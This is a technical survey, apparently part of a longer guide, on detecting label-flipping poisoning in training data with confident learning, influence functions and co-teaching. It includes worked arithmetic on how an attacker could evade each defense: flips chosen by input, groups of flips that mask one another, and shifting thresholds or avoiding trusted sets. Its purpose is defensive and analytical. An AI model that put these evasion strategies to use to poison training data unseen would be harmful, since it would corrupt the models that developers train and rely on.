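The second condition makes the rate for true dogs the largest of the rates being averaged. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the "dog" threshold is at most the probability that the model gives to every true dog. All true dogs therefore reach that threshold, including those labeled "cat". If a dog also reaches the "cat" threshold, it is still counted as a dog, because the first condition ensures that "dog" has the higher probability.

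A second theorem allows the model to be wrong about every example, provided that no error moves a probability across a threshold and no example reaches two thresholds. In one of the paper's examples, a picture of a dog is labeled "fox". Its ideal dog probability is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.8, so the model can underestimate the probability by up to 0.1 and still catch the wrong label. The theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion, because the flags depend only on which side of each threshold a probability falls.

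All the dogs fall on the same side of the threshold because the noise is class-conditional. If some dogs were more likely than others to be mislabeled, an ideal model would give them a lower probability for "dog". The threshold is an average, so those dogs could easily fall below it.

### Experiments on random flips

Northcutt and colleagues flipped labels in CIFAR-10 at random, with rates that depended only on the pair of classes, which satisfies the assumption exactly. They then cleaned the data, retrained a network and measured its accuracy on the unaltered test set. The results below are for noise concentrated in relatively few pairs of classes:

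| Method | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 70% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 78.2% | 57.3% | 26.8% |
| Co-teaching | 80.6% | 58.1% | 26.0% |
| INCV (repeated cross-validation) | 89.2% | 73.6% | 29.7% |
| Remove if most probable class differs | 89.9% | 84.2% | 30.6% |
| Confident joint | 91.3% | 86.9% | 34.5% |
| Prune by noise rate | 90.9% | 87.2% | 36.4% |

Most of the improvement came from cross-validation and removal, since even the simplest rule recovered nearly 12 points at 20% noise. The thresholds added another one to four points. At 70% noise, none of the methods produced a useful classifier.

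At 20% noise, the confident joint had a recall of 88% and a precision of 70%. With 50,000 training images, it therefore removed about 8,800 wrong labels and 3,800 correct ones, or 9% of the correct examples. At 40% noise, it removed about 17% of the correct examples. The retrained models were still far better than those trained on the uncleaned data, so CIFAR-10 evidently has enough images to tolerate the loss. The experiment didn't measure which kinds of images the method removed.

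The method also worked with a much simpler model on about a million Amazon product reviews, where it raised accuracy from 84.4% to 90.1% after 50 passes through the data. But the comparison favored the method, because Northcutt and colleagues wanted a data set with many wrong labels and built it by adding a random sample of the other reviews to 244,000 that confident learning had already flagged.

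### An audit of ten test sets

Real annotators' mistakes are a harder test, because they aren't class-conditional. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to look for label errors in ten benchmark data sets. They showed the flagged examples to paid reviewers, five per example, along with the original label and the model's suggestion. They counted a flag as confirmed if fewer than three reviewers supported the original label.

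| Data set | Contents | Flagged examples checked | Confirmed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 275 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 2,235 | 26% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs, 256 classes | 2,360 | 19% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5,440 | 54% |
| QuickDraw | Doodles | 2,500 | 75% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 93 | 88% |
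| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 55% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 1,000 | 73% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 90% |

On average across the data sets, reviewers confirmed 51% of the label errors that confident learning flagged. The rate was much lower on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which had few errors. Confident learning flagged 275 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test labels, and reviewers confirmed that 54 were wrong. If an attacker flips only a few labels, most of the labels a defender flags could likewise be correct.

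"Confirmed wrong" also covers examples where the reviewers couldn't agree, or where both labels or neither applied. A majority of reviewers preferred the model's suggestion for only 18 of the 275 flagged CIFAR-10 images. Automatically relabeling all 275 would have corrected those 18 and given wrong labels to the 221 that were already labeled correctly. This is a strong argument for removal or human review over automatic relabeling, at least on data that is already fairly clean.

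Many of the false flags were hard examples, such as a close-up of part of an antique sewing machine and an image correctly labeled "airplane" that showed a runway from inside the cockpit.

The audit also gives some idea of how much the method misses. Experts reviewed a sample of ImageNet images and found label problems in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the others. Because the method had left 89% of the images unflagged, most of the problems were in unflagged images. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that close to 20% of the labels had some problem, compared with the 6% they had found by checking flags. In more than half of the problems among unflagged images, both labels applied, which matters less to a defender than a dog labeled "cat". Even allowing for those cases, recall was far below the 84% to 91% that the confident joint achieved on random flips in CIFAR-10.

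### Flips chosen by their inputs

An attacker can break the class-conditional assumption by choosing which dogs to flip. Imagine a training set of 100 cats and 100 dogs, 25 of them small dogs that the model can tell apart from the rest. Assume too that the model has learned exactly how often each kind of animal has each label. These are the results of flipping some of the dogs to "cat":

| Labels flipped | Dog probability of the flipped dogs | "Dog" threshold | Flips caught |
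|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of all 100 dogs, at random | 0.85 | 0.85 | 15 of 15 |
| 15 of the 25 small dogs | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0 of 15 |
| 5 of the 25 small dogs | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0 of 5 |

In the first row, every dog has the same probability and the theorem holds. In the second row, the ordinary dogs keep the "dog" threshold high while the flips lower the small dogs' probability. The flipped dogs reach neither the "dog" threshold nor the "cat" threshold, so the confident joint leaves them out. It then contains no errors, and the ranking rules remove nothing because they use its error count to decide how many examples to remove.

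In the third row, only a fifth of the small dogs have the wrong label, and the model gives each of them a much higher probability of being a dog than a cat. The more careful threshold still misses these flips because 0.80 is below the average probability for a dog. If the flips were scattered among the small dogs, a vote among ten neighbors would correct nearly all of them, and the simple rule of removing labels that differ from the most probable class would catch them too.

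Real models are less certain about ordinary dogs, which lowers the threshold. At 0.75, the method would catch all five flips in the third row but still none in the second. The calculation shows that the guarantee fails when flips depend on the input, but it would take an experiment to measure how often the method misses such flips in practice.

### Flips that the model learns

Cross-validation prevents a model from memorizing the label it will be used to check, but the model can still learn the same mistake from other wrong labels. In the earlier case, a region has 250 examples of one class, and the attacker has flipped 200 of their labels. With four-fold cross-validation, each model trains on about 188 of these examples, of which about 150 have the wrong label. It then gives the wrong class a probability of about 0.8 for the remaining 62 or so.

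The method misses all 200 flips whatever the wrong class's threshold is. If the threshold is below 0.8, the method flags the 50 correct labels instead, and if it is above 0.8, the method flags nothing in the region.

Using several kinds of classifier, as Brodley and Friedl did, would help only if at least one of them failed to learn the pattern. They also warned that when errors are systematic, a model can score well in cross-validation because it has learned the errors, which are also present in the labels used to test it. High accuracy on held-out training data is therefore no evidence that the labels are clean.

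### Flips that move a threshold

Each threshold is an average over examples with a given label, so an attacker can change it by changing which examples have that label. The ten photographs above include a case of this. Before the attacker flipped F from "dog" to "cat", the average cat probability of the photographs labeled "cat" was 0.78. Adding F, with a cat probability of 0.10, lowered it to 0.667. J, the real dog that looks like a cat, has a cat probability of 0.70. It would have been safe under the old threshold, but the method flags it under the new one. (This keeps the probabilities fixed. Retraining on the flipped label would change them slightly.)

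An attacker could exploit this by adding conspicuous flips to one class so that the defense discards hard examples from another. The defense would catch the conspicuous flips, but the attacker may accept losing them if correct examples are discarded too. Repeating the cleaning after removing the first flagged examples would restore the threshold, but it would not recover the correct examples already removed.

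The attacker can also raise the threshold by flipping the labels of the dogs with the lowest dog probabilities, which removes them from the "dog" average. Those dogs were already the least likely to reach the threshold, and now they are further below it.

### Tests against attackers

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack designed specifically to evade confident learning, so the weaknesses described above rest on argument and arithmetic. In the closest test, Dey and Islam found that much of the FLIP backdoor still worked after confident learning. FLIP selects which labels to flip based on their inputs, but it doesn't take the defense into account. Dey and Islam's adaptive attacker targeted two other detectors.

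*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) describes an attack that flips labels during training. Each training step draws a small batch of clean examples, and the attacker chooses which labels to flip in the part of the batch it controls. Confident learning cleans a stored data set once, before the final training run, so it would miss these flips. A defender would have to check the labels again as they enter each batch, or prevent anyone from changing them after cleaning.

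*Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping* (2026) proposes defending a system that recognizes people's movements from radar signals by selecting confidently labeled examples. Because the system learns from pairs of examples, the defense also selects confident pairs, then fine-tunes the network in a second phase. The method is related to confident learning but uses a different algorithm. It probably shares confident learning's weakness to consistent flips, since a group of recordings mislabeled in the same way can look confidently labeled.

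### Adding estimates of uncertainty

Confident learning relies on the probabilities from a network's final layer, which can be high even when the network has little basis for its prediction. Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification*, replaced these probabilities with estimates from Monte Carlo dropout. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input through the network many times, switching off a different random set of units each time. If the predictions vary widely, the network is uncertain.

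Some of their variants also use entropy, which measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability across the classes:

$$H = -\sum_j \hat p_j \log \hat p_j.$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. It can therefore separate an image that clearly belongs to another class from one for which the model spreads probability across several classes, even when both have a low probability for their given label. Other variants combine several detectors, including the original "prune by noise rate" rule.

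Jakubik and colleagues tested these methods on four image datasets, after swapping labels between similar classes to imitate human mistakes. They report that their methods found wrong labels more accurately than ordinary confident learning, and that training without the flagged examples gave higher accuracy than training on the full set. But the swaps depended only on an image's class, and they say they did not study errors that depend on the individual image.

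Better uncertainty estimates should help with hard examples, which often produce unstable predictions, but they seem less likely to stop an attacker who consistently flips the labels in a region. The network has learned the wrong label there from many examples, so switching off random units may barely change its prediction. If the attacker flips only some of the labels in a region, the network may be uncertain about every example there, and a defense that spares uncertain examples would also spare the flipped ones.

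## Influence functions as detectors of wrong labels

The most direct way to find out whether a training example does harm is to train the model with and without it. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, did this for SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores emails by the words they contain. Their defense, Reject on Negative Impact, tests one email at a time:

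1. From the pool of training emails, draw 20 to train on and 50 to validate on.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the email under test.
3. Count how many more of the 50 validation emails the filter gets wrong when its training includes the extra email.
4. Do this for five separate draws and average the results. Reject the email if it causes too many extra mistakes.

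The attacker in this study wrote emails but did not control their labels. Each "dictionary attack" email was correctly labeled as spam and contained tens of thousands of ordinary words, which a filter trained on it began to treat as signs of spam. Training on an attack email reduced the number of legitimate emails the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25 in a validation set. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between those numbers caught every attack email and flagged none of the 120 ordinary spam emails.

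The defense failed against a "focused" attack, which used only words likely to appear in one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. That email wasn't in the validation set, so the test did not detect the harm.

Five draws require up to ten training runs per email, or 100,000 for a pool of 10,000. This is practical when each run amounts to counting the words in about 20 emails. Leaving out each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images in turn would require training 50,001 networks. The effect of leaving out one image would also be much harder to detect, because one example in 50,000 affects the model far less than one in 21.

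### A formula instead of retraining

Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how removing a training example would change a model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

The derivation starts from a trained model. Its parameters $\hat\theta$ minimize the average loss $R(\theta)$ over *n* training examples. Now give one example *z* a little extra weight ε, so that the new parameters $\theta_\epsilon$ minimize $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$. At a minimum the gradient, which is the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each parameter, is zero:

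$$\nabla R(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

Write Δ for the change in the parameters, $\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$. When Δ is small, $\nabla R(\theta_\epsilon)$ is close to $\nabla R(\hat\theta) + H\Delta$. Here *H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how quickly each slope changes as each parameter moves. The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero because training had already reached the minimum. Dropping the products of two small quantities leaves

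$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Removing the example is the same as setting ε to −1/*n*. To get the effect on the loss of some other example *z′*, multiply by that example's own gradient:

$$I(z, z') = -\nabla L(z', \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which *z* pulls the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a change in the parameters, which is large if the other training examples constrain them only weakly. The gradient on the left gives the resulting change in the loss on *z′*. A positive result means that giving *z* more weight would raise the loss on *z′*, so *z* harms the model's prediction on *z′*.

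The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum and that the loss is strictly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Regularized logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, satisfies both assumptions, but neural networks generally satisfy neither.

The Hessian also takes a lot of computation. A ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, has 11 million parameters, so its Hessian has more than 10¹⁴ entries. Koh and Liang avoid building the full matrix by solving for $H^{-1}\nabla L(z')$ iteratively, then take the dot product of the result with the gradient of each training example. Other researchers use only the network's last layer or only the diagonal of the Hessian.

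### Harm to trusted examples and self-influence

A defender with a trusted set can average $I(z, z')$ over it. The average estimates how much a training example harms predictions on that set, which is what Reject on Negative Impact measures.

Without a trusted set, the defender can calculate an example's influence on its own loss, called self-influence. Leaving out the minus sign makes larger scores more suspicious:

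$$S(z) = \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Dividing *S* by *n* gives roughly how much the loss on *z* would rise if the model were trained without *z*. The rise is usually small for a correct label, because other examples support it, but often larger for a wrong label, which tends to lack that support.

Self-influence does not measure harm. Koh and Liang's formula for two-class logistic regression shows what it measures instead:

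$$S(z) = (1 - p)^2 \; x^\top H^{-1} x,$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the example's label. The factor $x^\top H^{-1} x$ is large for unusual inputs. Suppose that it is 1 for a typical email with a flipped label and a *p* of 0.2, so the email's self-influence is 0.64. An unusual but correctly labeled email might have a *p* of 0.7 and a factor of 8, which gives 0.72. The unusual email then looks more suspicious than the flipped one, even though the model predicts its label correctly. A filter based on loss alone would have spared this hard example.

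### Early experiments

Koh and Liang tested self-influence on 4,147 training emails from the Enron1 spam collection. They flipped a random 10% of the labels and trained a logistic regression model on the emails' word counts. They then simulated a person checking emails from the top of a ranked list and correcting any flipped labels. They repeated this 40 times with different flips.

Koh and Liang plotted the share of flips found against the share of emails checked. With a perfect ranking, a person would find all 415 or so flips after checking 10% of the emails, compared with only a tenth of them in a random order. Ranking by self-influence led to flips being found faster than ranking by training loss, a natural alternative that takes less compute.

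In logistic regression, the two rankings differ only because of the factor for unusual inputs. This factor probably helped because a model can fit a wrong label on an email full of rare words by adjusting the weights of those words. The loss is then low even though the label is wrong, and the factor makes up for this. It also makes unusual emails with correct labels look more suspicious, but here a person checked each one before changing anything.

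Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, removed the Hessian altogether. Their method, TracIn, uses checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved during training:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_i \eta_i \, \nabla L(z, \theta_i) \cdot \nabla L(z', \theta_i).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the *i*-th checkpoint and $\eta_i$ is the size of the training steps around it. The sum estimates how much training on *z* lowered the loss on *z′*, so a positive score now means that *z* was helpful. An example's self-influence is the sum over the checkpoints of its squared gradient length, multiplied by the step size.

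Checkpoints matter because a large network eventually fits wrong labels too. Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, each to the wrong class with the highest probability under a model trained on clean data. A network trained on the altered data matched 99.6% of its training labels, so it must have fitted at least 96% of the wrong ones. Its test accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 93.4% after training on the original labels. By the end of training, its gradients contained little information about which labels were wrong, but at earlier checkpoints it had not yet learned many of the wrong labels.

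The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the altered labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions calculated on the last layer. TracIn's top 10,000 images included over 4,000 of the 5,000 wrong labels and nearly 6,000 correct ones. A person could check all of these images and keep the correctly labeled ones, but a defense that automatically deleted all 10,000 would lose up to 13% of the correctly labeled data.

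### Recent evaluations

More recent tests have mostly kept using random flips in familiar data sets. *f-INE* (2025) describes a method that allows for the randomness of training and compares it with three others on MNIST's handwritten digits, with 20% of the labels wrong. The method's average recall was almost identical to TracIn's and 3.8% better than that of ordinary influence functions. *Integrated Influence* (2025) reports similar AUROCs for all the methods it compares, on samples of 1,000 images with 10% of the labels flipped. The choice of influence method seems to make little difference on this kind of test.

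Much of the remaining progress is in reducing computation. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) shrinks each gradient by randomly dropping entries. In tests on language models fine-tuned on five two-class tasks with 20% of the labels flipped, this detected wrong labels about as well as gradient compression methods that need more computation, and sometimes better. The same formulas can also score the preference labels used to train reward models.

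Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, tested label flips in a single direction. Using MNIST's 4s and 9s, they relabeled a random 20% of the 9s as 4s, then averaged each training image's influence on the test digits that the model misclassified. At one threshold, the averaged score flagged almost 90% of the flipped images (about 1,070) and only 0.40% of the others (about 42), for a precision of 96%.

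The method needs correct labels for the misclassified test digits, so it relies on a trusted set. The task also suits the method unusually well. Only 9s were flipped, so most of the model's errors were probably 9s classified as 4s, which are easy to trace to the flipped labels. On chest X-rays, with 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs flipped to negative, the flipped examples still tended to have higher scores, but the separation was much weaker.

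Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, compared self-influence with three scores that require clean validation data. They used TracIn throughout, on three image data sets and three tables of measurements. Self-influence was best at finding labels changed uniformly at random. They describe it as effective when more than 10% of the labels are wrong, but the FLIP backdoor can succeed with only 2% flipped. They did not study deliberate poisoning.

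One reason a validation set may not help is that a flipped label's effects on different classes can cancel out. Suppose a dog photograph flipped to "cat" raises the loss on ten validation dogs by 0.1 each and lowers it on ten validation cats by the same amount. The total change is zero, so the flip looks harmless. Adding up absolute values avoids this, but it makes a very helpful example look the same as a very harmful one. Another of the scores adds up the influence within each class separately, so a lower loss on cats can't offset a higher loss on dogs.

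Self-influence can also find labeling errors that nobody introduced on purpose. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, ranked the original MNIST training set by self-influence and judged 16 of the top 20 digits to be mislabeled or ambiguous, including 3s that looked more like 8s. Automatic deletion would also lose the ambiguous digits, which are hard examples.

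### Flips that mask one another

All these scores can fail when several similar examples have the same wrong label. For example, if ten identical inputs have true label 0 and an attacker flips some of the labels to 1, the model must still give all ten the same prediction, θ. Its loss on an input labeled $y$ is $(\theta - y)^2$, so the average loss is lowest when θ is the mean of the ten labels.

The gradient for each example is $2(\theta - y)$ and the Hessian is 2, so self-influence is $2(\theta - y)^2$, or twice the squared residual. If a trusted example has the same input and the correct label, 0, the influence of a training example on it is $-2\theta(\theta - y)$.

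| Labels flipped | Prediction | Squared residual, flipped | Squared residual, correct | Influence on trusted example, flipped | Influence on trusted example, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 | +0.48 | −0.32 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | +0.48 | −0.72 |

A single flip has 81 times the self-influence of a correct label. With four flips, the ratio is only 2.25, and hard examples elsewhere in the data could easily score higher than the flips. With six, the correct labels have higher self-influence than the flipped ones, so a defender who deleted the four highest-scoring examples would remove every correct label.

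The influence on the trusted example has the right sign in every row. Each flipped label raises the example's loss and each correct label lowers it, no matter how many labels the attacker has flipped.

Garima and colleagues describe a related problem with removing one example at a time. If the training set contains near copies of an example, deleting one may have almost no effect even though together they matter a great deal. In the case of four flips, removing one lowers the prediction only from 0.40 to 0.33, while removing all four lowers it to 0.

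They argue that TracIn handles copies better because it measures what each one contributed during training. This helps when measuring influence on another example, but TracIn's self-influence scores are still higher for the minority label, even when that label is correct. Suppose six of ten copies have flipped labels and training starts from a prediction of 0.5. The predicted probability of the flipped label rises toward 0.6, so at every later checkpoint the correct labels have larger gradients and add more to their self-influence scores.

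The attacker therefore faces much the same task as against a vote among neighbors. In the earlier region, where 200 of the 250 labels were flipped, a model that treats the inputs alike would have a squared residual of 0.04 for each flipped label and 0.64 for each correct one.

### Relabeling by influence

Self-influence can suggest that a label is wrong, but it can't suggest a replacement. Influence on a trusted set can do both. Koh and Liang derived the effect of changing an example's input and noted that the same reasoning works for its label. If $z_t$ is a trusted example, changing a training label from *y* to *y′* changes the loss on $z_t$ by about

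$$-\frac{1}{n} \nabla L(z_t, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \big[\nabla L((x, y'), \hat\theta) - \nabla L((x, y), \hat\theta)\big].$$

A defender can calculate this for every possible class, average it over the trusted set, and choose the label with the lowest predicted loss. If no change would lower the loss, the defender keeps the original label. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) lists relabeling harmful examples among the established uses of influence functions and credits it to Kong and colleagues (2021).

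In the example with ten inputs, this rule gives the right labels even with six labels flipped, because changing a 1 to a 0 lowers the loss on the trusted example and changing a 0 to a 1 raises it. The risk is that the rule fits the labels to the trusted set. If that set is small, the rule could replace the correct label of a hard example because of a slight predicted gain.

Zhu and Cangelosi also suggest using influence to update the trained model directly, as if it had been trained with the repaired label from the start. Their formula has the wrong sign. With four of the ten labels flipped, repairing one should lower the prediction from 0.4 to 0.3, but their formula raises it to 0.5. Subtracting the update instead of adding it gives 0.3. They propose the direct update as future work and report no tests of it.

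### Reliability in deep networks

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) checked whether influence functions predict the effects of retraining. They ranked a set of training examples by estimated influence and by measured influence, then compared the two rankings using a correlation that is 1 when the orders match exactly.

On the Iris data set, which has 150 flowers with four measurements each, a tiny network reached a correlation of 0.97 with weight decay, which penalizes large parameters during training, and 0.51 without it. Widening a single layer from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and making the network deeper also reduced it. On ImageNet, even the measurements from retraining were noisy.

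Bae and colleagues replied that the comparison asks the wrong question. They traced the disagreement to five causes, of which three account for most of it:

- Retraining from scratch can take a network to a different solution, while an influence function looks only at small changes around the current one.
- Practical versions of the formula include a damping term, which makes the Hessian invertible but also keeps the estimated parameters close to the current ones.
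- Developers often stop training early, so part of the change after retraining comes from the additional training and not from the missing example.

The remaining two causes are errors in the approximation itself, and for most of the networks tested they were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions instead accurately estimate how the model would change if it stopped fitting one example while keeping its other predictions nearly the same. They argue that this estimate is still useful for finding mislabeled examples.

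Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth. They suspect a problem with how researchers measure an example's true effect, which is to remove the example and continue training from the current parameters. In larger networks, this extra training can make the loss jump as the model leaves its previous solution, so the measured value isn't a reliable standard either. But they too found that the correlation fell sharply for larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

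This dispute matters less to a defender who only wants wrong labels near the top of a list. Self-influence depends heavily on the size of an example's gradient, and TracIn detects random flips well without any Hessian. Accuracy matters more for influence on a trusted set, where an error can make a harmful example look helpful. Zhu and Cangelosi tested predictions of how networks would behave when trained on random halves of the data. The predictions had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.50 with the networks' actual outputs, which is informative but far from exact.

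A more serious limitation against attackers is that the method depends on the model not changing much, as Koh and Liang note. They leave the effect of whole groups of examples as an open question, and an attacker who flips thousands of labels together can change the model a great deal.

### Attacks on the scores

Several studies have shown that an attacker can manipulate influence scores, but they give the attacker powers that a label flipper may not have.

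In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), the attacker controls the test input. Only the test example's gradient in the influence formula depends on that input, so a small change to the image can alter the scores of all the training examples at once. The paper's analysis suggests that the problem grows with the number of input features. In label cleaning, the equivalent attacker would be able to alter the images in the trusted set.

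Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, studied an attacker who controls the training process but leaves the data and labels unchanged. The attacker wants a chosen example to look valuable, perhaps because a company pays for data according to its influence. To do this, the attacker searches for a model that is nearly as accurate as the honestly trained one but in which the chosen example ranks first by influence. The experiments used linear classifiers on features from a trained network, with 50 random targets in each of three image data sets. The attack succeeded for 64% to 88% of the targets while keeping accuracy within three percentage points of the honestly trained model's.

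The easiest examples to move to the top were those that already ranked very high or very low. A very damaging flipped label would probably rank at one of these extremes, so a dishonest contractor who both trained the model and audited the labels might be able to disguise it. Yadav and colleagues suggest checking that the model is at a minimum of the loss, as influence functions assume, or requiring cryptographic proof of honest training.

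Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, studied a data seller who can change images but keeps their labels. Their target was the memorization score:

$$\text{mem}(z) = P(\text{correct on } z \text{ after training with } z) - P(\text{correct on } z \text{ after training without } z),$$

where "correct" means that the model predicts the label *z* has in the training set. This is self-influence measured by retraining, using predictions instead of loss. It is high for many wrong labels, but also for rare examples that a model may need to memorize to be accurate.

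The seller treats each image as a table of numbers and replaces it with the table's pseudoinverse, a generalized form of the matrix inverse. The result looks like no ordinary image, so a network can learn its label only by memorizing it. In tests with 100 trained networks per run, changing ten images raised their average scores above those of unaltered images by this much:

| Images changed | MNIST | SVHN (photographed house numbers) | CIFAR-10 |
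|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The effect shrank as the number of altered images grew. This may be due to masking, in which a network that trains on many such images can learn some of them from the others.

This attack raises scores, while a label flipper wants to lower them. It could still help a flipper who can also submit images, because strange images with correct labels would fill the top of the list and use up the time available for checking. Do and colleagues argue that inspecting images by eye doesn't scale to large data sets, but pseudoinverse images look so odd that a quick look at the top of the list should reveal many of them.

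An attacker who controls only labels can use influence functions to plan the attack more directly. Koh and Liang used them to alter training images. Targeting one test image at a time, they reversed the model's prediction on 335 of 591 test images by making invisible changes to a single training image. They noted that the same approach could work for discrete changes, such as flipped labels, but did not test it. An adaptive attacker could use influence functions to estimate the damage from each flip, then favor groups of similar examples whose flips would mask one another.

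### How much protection a trusted set gives

In the masking example, one trusted example could expose any number of flips, but only because it had the same input as they did. If no trusted example resembles the flipped ones, the flips may barely affect the loss on the trusted set, so their scores will be close to zero. The focused attack on SpamBayes got past Reject on Negative Impact in this way. A backdoor can escape detection for the same reason, because an ordinary trusted set contains no inputs with the trigger.

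An attacker who cannot see the trusted set may still succeed by targeting a group so small that the set happens to contain no examples of it. A random trusted set of 200 examples has a 2% chance of missing a group that makes up 2% of the data, and a 37% chance of missing one that makes up 0.5%.

An attacker who can read the trusted set doesn't need luck to avoid detection. The attacker can find a group with no trusted examples and flip labels only there. In a group that has trusted examples, the attacker can choose flips that harm some of them and help others, so that the average influence is near zero. Scoring each class separately or using absolute values would make this harder, but an attacker who knows the scoring rule can account for that too.

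Keeping the trusted set secret helps, though perhaps not completely. When Yadav and colleagues calculated influence on test images that the attacker had not seen, moving an example to the very top of the ranking became harder, but the attack still often placed it near the top. The attack probably still worked because these images came from the same source as the ones the attacker had seen.

A defender can gain more by choosing the trusted examples after the training labels are final, because the attacker must then decide which labels to flip without knowing which examples will be used to check them. Drawing a minimum number of trusted examples from each group the defender can identify in advance, instead of sampling at random, also ensures that the small groups among them are represented.

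## Co-teaching and the flips that defeat low-loss selection

Confident learning and influence functions are methods for finding wrong labels in a stored data set. Small-loss selection instead cleans the data during training. At each step, the network trains only on the examples it already fits best.

Low-loss selection relies on the order in which networks learn. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) builds on earlier findings that a deep network fits clean, easy examples in its first passes through the data and memorizes wrong labels later. So for a while, wrong labels have a higher loss than most correct ones.

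A small calculation shows why. Suppose that a training set contains 100 similar photographs of dogs, some with wrong labels, and that an untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1. With cross-entropy loss, the first training step pushes each class's output up or down in proportion to the share of labels naming that class minus the probability that the network gives it:

| Labels on the 100 dogs | Push toward "dog" | Push toward "cat" | Push toward each other class |
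|---|---|---|---|
| 60 "dog", 40 spread evenly over nine classes | +0.50 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| 60 "dog", 40 "cat" | +0.50 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| 40 "dog", 60 "cat" | +0.30 | +0.50 | −0.10 |

In the first row, the wrong labels differ from one another, so the network learns "dog" almost as if they weren't there. It can fit them only by memorizing individual photographs, which takes longer. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) gives the same reason why small-loss selection works on random flips. In the second row, the network starts learning both labels at once, and in the third it learns the wrong label faster.

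### Two networks that choose for each other

A network that picks its own training examples can reinforce its own mistakes. If it gives a wrong label a low loss early on, it keeps training on that label and the loss falls further. Co-teaching tries to prevent this by using two networks:

1. Start two networks with the same design but different random parameters.
2. Draw a batch of training examples (128 in the experiments) and have each network calculate its loss on all of them.
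3. Let each network select the share *R* of the batch on which its loss is lowest.
4. Update the first network on the second network's selection, and the second on the first's.
5. After each epoch, meaning one full pass through the training set, recalculate *R*.

The keep rate after epoch *t* is

$$R(t) = 1 - \min\left(\frac{\tau t}{T_k},\; \tau\right),$$

where τ (tau) is the share of examples that the networks eventually drop and $T_k$ is the number of epochs they take to reach it. With τ at 0.2 and $T_k$ at 10, the networks keep 98% of each batch after one epoch, 90% after five and 80% from the tenth onward. They can safely train on nearly everything at first because they have not yet begun to memorize wrong labels.

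Han and colleagues expect two networks with different starting points to make different mistakes, so each should filter out some of the errors that the other lets through. Co-teaching never deletes examples permanently, so one that both networks drop in one epoch can return in the next if its loss has fallen.

### The original results

Han and colleagues tested co-teaching on random flips of two kinds. One kind spread each class's wrong labels evenly over the other classes, and the other gave them all to a single class. These are the CIFAR-10 results, averaged over the last ten epochs, next to MentorNet, an earlier method that uses small-loss selection with only one network doing the choosing:

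| Random flips | No defense | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, spread evenly | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| 50%, spread evenly | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| 45%, all to one class | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |

Small-loss selection itself produced most of the gain on evenly spread flips, while the second network mattered more when the wrong labels formed a pattern. On CIFAR-100, co-teaching raised accuracy from 25.2% to 41.4% with half of the labels flipped evenly, but only from 32.0% to 34.8% with 45% flipped to one class.

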